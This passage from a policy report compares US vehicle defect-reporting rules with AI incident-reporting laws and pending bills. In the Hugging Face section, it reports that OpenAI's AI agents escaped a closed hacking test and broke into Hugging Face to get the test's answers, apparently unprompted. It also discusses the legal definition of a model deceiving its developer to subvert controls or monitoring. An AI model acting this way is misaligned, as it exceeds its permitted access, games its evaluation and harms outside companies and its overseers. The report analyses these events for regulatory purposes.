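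However, the order would have missed most of the behavior behind Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone recalls because the cars did not hit anything. NHTSA learned about the school-bus incidents from news reports.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then GM's self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

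Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, the part that most clearly involved its software. In a consent order in September 2024, it agreed to pay $1.5 million. That November, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. By then it had recalled its 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

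The one-day deadline did not help here, and a five-day deadline would not have helped either. When a crash triggers the duty to report, there is no argument about when the company decided it had a defect, but the company still controls how the crash is described, and an AI developer usually holds the best recording.

### Should the order survive?

Companies objected that the original order produced duplicate reports. If one company built the car, another developed the driving system and a third ran the fleet, all three might have to report the same crash. They also had to send updates on a fixed schedule and file monthly reports even when they had nothing new to report. The 2025 amendment dropped most of these requirements. Now only one company generally has to report each crash, unless another has different information.

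The industry had a good point about duplicate reports, which make crashes harder to count and give NHTSA little information. But the amendment also narrowed which crashes companies must report. For example, they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car had to be towed.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, had urged the incoming Transportation Secretary in January 2025 to keep and improve the order, after Reuters reported that advisers to President-elect Trump wanted to scrap it. Consumer Reports argued that NHTSA needs the data to track safety trends, identify risks and develop performance standards. When the amendment came out, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized it for excluding certain crashes and not seriously addressing underreporting.

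Underreporting is the more serious of the two complaints. The deadline runs from when the company hears about a crash, and NHTSA acknowledges that some makers of Level 2 systems may never hear about one unless the owner contacts them. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will therefore tend to report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if its cars are just as safe. After reporting a crash, a company must pass on any new information it receives but does not have to look for it. Companies also do not have to disclose how many miles their cars have driven, so the public cannot tell from these reports alone whose cars crash most often.

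## Which AI incident laws resemble the rule, and what would carry over?

Writers on general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have cited NHTSA as a precedent without taking up its five-day rule. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues go the furthest in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, arguing that the US should collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use, as it does for drugs, planes and cars. They point to NHTSA's defect reports, its early warning reporting, its recall authority and the crash reports that companies testing automated vehicles once had to file within a day. But they recommend mandatory reporting only for a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reporting for everything else. They do not suggest requiring a company to report within five working days of deciding that its model is defective.

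*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses NHTSA's defect reports in one sentence and a footnote. Gailmard, Spence and one of their co-authors also worked on that report, so the two citations come from closely connected researchers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and pesticides, but not road vehicles. Nobody appears to have proposed the five-day rule itself for general-purpose AI. AI laws that resemble it most likely do so because their drafters faced similar problems.

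### How the AI laws compare

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the three laws define that term identically.

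Two bills in Congress would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

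| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report | Maximum penalty | Power to order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 573 | Determination of a safety-related defect or noncompliance | Five working days | NHTSA | $27,874 per vehicle, up to $139,356,994 | NHTSA can order a recall |
| California SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | None |
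| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
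| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowledge or reasonable belief that a listed behavior, security breach or dangerous capability has appeared | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per day | Only to correct reporting failures |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation per day | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

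The EU's rules come closest to NHTSA's, because the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, both receives the reports and can seek a recall. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the AI Act sets no deadline. The deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, which allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

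Both American bills handle GM's kind of delay better than Part 573 does. The FRONTIER Act's reporting period starts once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not delay it by declining to reach a conclusion. The bill would write into statute roughly the "should have determined" standard from the X-car case.

Their penalties also grow with the length of the delay, which Part 573's do not. For a single violation as long as GM's admitted concealment, roughly 600 days, the maximum would be:

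FRONTIER Act: 600 days × $1 million = $600 million

AI Incident Reporting Act: 600 days × $2 million = $1.2 billion

GM's civil penalty was $35 million.

A developer operating in three states and the EU could soon have to report the same incident to all of them, on different schedules. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that burden by barring states from imposing their own incident reporting duties on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the Act targets. If Congress passed the Act, the federal definition of an incident would matter a great deal, because no state could add a broader one.

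### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI explained its part on July 21. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

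Only California's law was in force at the time, and it may not have required a report. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

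Arnold and Llerena go through these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The breach happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to test hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

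Their main complaint is that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before knowing whether to report it, even though reports are meant to get that information to the government. Part 573 has much the same flaw.

Both bills would probably have covered the breach. The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone suffers harm. It does not define the phrase, but agents that leave a closed test and attack another company seem to qualify. Moran's bill covers a model that circumvents safeguards or tries to obtain unauthorized access. It exempts some behavior in tests designed to elicit that behavior, but OpenAI's test was not meant to elicit an escape. Moran's bill would apply only to models the Secretary of Commerce had designated.

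If OpenAI first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement on Thursday, July 16, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on Sunday, July 19, and Moran's seven-day deadline on July 23. OpenAI's public explanation came between the two, on July 21. If the company knew about the breach earlier, both deadlines would also have been earlier.

### What a defect duty would have required

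A duty copied from Part 573 might have let OpenAI stay silent for much longer, because the company would first have had to decide that something was defective. The defect could have been the agents' readiness to break into another company's systems, or the test environment that failed to contain them. OpenAI might also have blamed its researchers' decision to turn safeguards off, which was not a product flaw. GM took years to decide whether a switch was defective, and the switch was far easier to understand.

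Part 573 also covers only products that have left the manufacturer's direct control, and at least one of the models was unreleased. A car is most dangerous once it is on the road, but an AI agent can attack outsiders while its developer is still testing it, so an AI version of the rule would have to cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and calls for developers to state whether an incident involved it.

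Once OpenAI had made a determination, though, a report in the style of Part 573 would have been far more useful than what the states ask for, which Arnold and Llerena describe as little more than a date and a brief summary. They list questions that OpenAI's voluntary account did not answer, including how the company detected the breach, how long that took and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A carmaker has to answer questions of this kind in its chronology.

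The rule on suppliers would help too. The agents got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability, and other companies may use the same software. Just as a carmaker names the supplier of a defective part, an AI developer could name the maker of the flawed software. A company that sells access to a defective model could also name the businesses that have built products on it. Naming those businesses would be especially valuable, because Bommasani and colleagues note that risks in a general-purpose model often carry over to the products that rely on it.

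### Can a general-purpose model have a defect?

Brakes that fail to stop a car are defective no matter who is driving. A general-purpose model has no single function by which to judge it defective, and an ability to find software vulnerabilities helps both those who repair systems and those who attack them. A developer could often argue that its model worked as designed and that the user was at fault.

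Vehicle law has also managed with a vague definition, since "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. The government can also rely on a pattern of unexplained failures. But a judge can compare a car's failure rate with those of similar cars, which is partly how GM won the X-car case. Nobody has failure rates of that quality for AI models. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can learn little about the size of a risk from incident reports unless it also knows how much people use the model. AI developers could send usage figures, much as carmakers send production figures.

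Judging a model against its developer's own safety claims might be easier. Large developers in California already have to publish a safety framework, and a regulator could treat a serious failure to meet it as a defect. Companies would then have reason to promise as little as possible, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days.

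### Can a developer recall a model?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for all users at once, much as Waymo can update its whole fleet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

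The FRONTIER Act would create a narrower power for this purpose. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90, which could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the order could cover development and internal use as well as public release. It would require an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas NHTSA can order a recall over a defect that might kill one person.

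Open-weight models are much harder to recall. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can copy them and no order can delete every copy. Car recalls are never complete either, and a notice would still let hosting platforms take the model down and businesses switch to a corrected version. That is worth doing for a flaw that users want fixed, such as an agent that deletes files by mistake. But someone using a model to plan an attack will keep the old copy. A government would have to address that danger before the weights are published, and an incident report would come too late for that.

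NHTSA's practice of counting completed repairs would need to change, even for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could truthfully report 100% completion on the first day, so it should instead have to show that the dangerous behavior has stopped. Waymo's school-bus recall suggests that showing this could take months.

### Do penalties make companies less candid?

Wei and Heim distinguish between collecting incident reports to learn how to prevent future incidents and collecting them to hold someone accountable. They found that few systems achieve both purposes, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Governments may therefore need a separate system for each. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for aviation workers, and pilots who report to a confidential program run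 by NASA get some protection from FAA penalties.

A mandatory rule depends less on goodwill, because failing to report is illegal. But a Part 573 report commits the company to an expensive repair and gives plaintiffs' lawyers information they can use in lawsuits, so companies have a strong incentive to delay. Moran's bill tries to reduce that incentive. It would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and bar governments from using its contents to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action. The government could still punish a failure to report, and could hold the developer liable for the incident itself using evidence it had obtained independently.

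These protections would probably produce fuller reports, but they fit badly with recalls. A court would have to decide whether the government could order a developer to fix a dangerous model if the Secretary had learned of it only from that developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets agencies use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety, which might allow such an order, but it also bars them from using the reports to regulate.

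Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies that report promptly and openly, unless they have been willfully negligent or committed misconduct. This seems a better compromise, because a company that waited would lose the protection. Recalls could still happen if the protection covered only punishment and companies still had to fix the problem.

### Could the agency handle the reports?

Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports in other fields, and recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms. Arnold and Llerena want broader criteria. They argue that the current duties require so little that lawmakers could apply them to many more events and save the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. If a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, they would accept a simple notice first and the details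 later. Part 573 already works this way, and this feature would carry over almost unchanged.

Moran's list may well be too broad. Besides incidents, it includes capabilities, such as the ability to materially speed up cyberattacks or AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety. Many new frontier models might meet at least one of these descriptions, and developers would then be filing reports about routine releases.

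Only a few companies train frontier models, so their reports are unlikely to overwhelm an agency. Complaints from the public could overwhelm it, as they did NHTSA. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may ignore those from the public. Ignoring public reports would save work, but one Cobalt owner described GM's ignition defect to NHTSA almost nine years before GM reported it.

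Checking whether developers' reports are complete is harder. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. Moran's bill would at least let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records and witnesses. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section contains no such power, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would receive the reports.

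The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private inspectors instead. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The largest would also have to retain a licensed verification organization with access to their unredacted records. That organization would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

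Auditors with that much access could catch an omission that a government office would never notice, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer would choose and pay them. The bill forbids tying an auditor's fee to the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. NHTSA's investigators do not have that conflict of interest, although they missed GM's defect even with the evidence in their files.
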